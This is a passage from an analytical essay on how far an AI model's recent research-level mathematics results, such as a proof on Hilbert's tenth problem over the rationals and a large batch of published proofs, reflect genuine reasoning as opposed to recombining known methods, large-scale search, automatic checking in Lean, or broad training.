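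This is good evidence because Sauer, who knows better than almost anyone where the technique had been used before, was stunned. It agrees with the training experiments in which small models applied a method from one topic to another, but this example is at the level of research. Still, it is only one case, and we heard of it because it was striking. Nobody has counted how many of the 372 results depend on a method from another field. If most of them apply their own field's usual methods more thoroughly, the release as a whole is weaker evidence of transfer than Sauer's example.

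The October result on Hilbert's tenth problem bears on a different weakness, which is that small models in *OMEGA* often failed when a familiar method stopped working. The original problem asked for a procedure that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none exists. The version for fractions remained open. According to Leech and colleagues, people were stuck because they could not define the whole numbers within the fractions by a suitable formula. The proof, by a much stronger model than those in *OMEGA*, does not need that definition. It relies on two other new results from the release, and parts of its approach may well have been in the literature.

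The two readings mostly disagree about whether recombining known ideas, as these proofs do, counts as reasoning. Mathematicians also recombine what they know. Sauer opens with the common saying that they have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. A definition of reasoning that excludes recombination would also exclude much of human mathematics. If recombination does count, the models have shown a great deal of reasoning, and they can depend on the literature and still have skill that extends well beyond any one problem.

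Goldberg's doubt about key ideas is harder to assess because people can describe almost any finished proof as a combination of earlier ones. To test it, they would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a new idea. None of these examples clearly shows a model inventing a concept that its training data lacked, as people once invented zero.

A developer could test how much the model depends on particular papers by retraining it without the work by Braun, Sauer and Alpert, or anything that cites it, and then giving it Sauer's two problems again. If the retrained model still solved them, it must have worked out the technique itself or found another method. If it failed repeatedly, the original model's success probably depended on having read about the technique, though not on having seen it used on those problems.

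### Search, checking and specialized training

A large search can make a weak solver look strong. In September, OpenAI ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

The typical October result needed far less computing than the Navier–Stokes effort. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each of the 4,000 attempts took that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published result. Failed attempts may have run longer, but brute force on the Navier–Stokes scale can't explain most of the release. Brute force may explain more of the quasi-Riemann proof, which didn't come from the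 standard procedure and probably took much more computing.

Automatic checking makes it practical to search for a proof by generating many attempts. Suppose a model writes a correct proof in 1% of its attempts. In 300 independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, but a person would have to find it among hundreds of wrong ones. A program such as Lean can do this instead, so the system looks reliable even though the model is usually wrong. The model must still produce the correct proof, because the checker only rejects incorrect ones.

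Checking also guards against false claims of success. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results had a complete proof in Lean. For these, people only need to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. The statement for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs in the release and repaired 14 others.

The choice of problems affects what we can conclude about reliability from the results, but not whether the proofs are correct. A model that solves one problem in eleven has solved a real problem, unlike a student who guesses one answer in eleven on a multiple-choice test. But because the rate is low, we can't predict from the successes how the model will do on the next problem. Henry Wilton, another mathematician in the Proofs and Prompts collection, argues that any serious scientific discussion of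 these tools requires OpenAI to share how it selected the problems and how often the attempts failed. The total number of attempts is only part of this information.

The model's training is the part we know least about. In February, OpenAI said a main goal for its new model was more rigorous thinking that could continue for many hours. It has not published the mathematics its models learned from, so outsiders can't tell how much they practiced on research-level proofs, or in which fields. Extensive practice of that kind wouldn't put the solutions in the training data, but it would make the methods, and ways of combining them, much more familiar. The model's range across 17 fields may therefore come from broad training in mathematics. If so, it would be weak evidence of how the model reasons about a contract or a logic puzzle.
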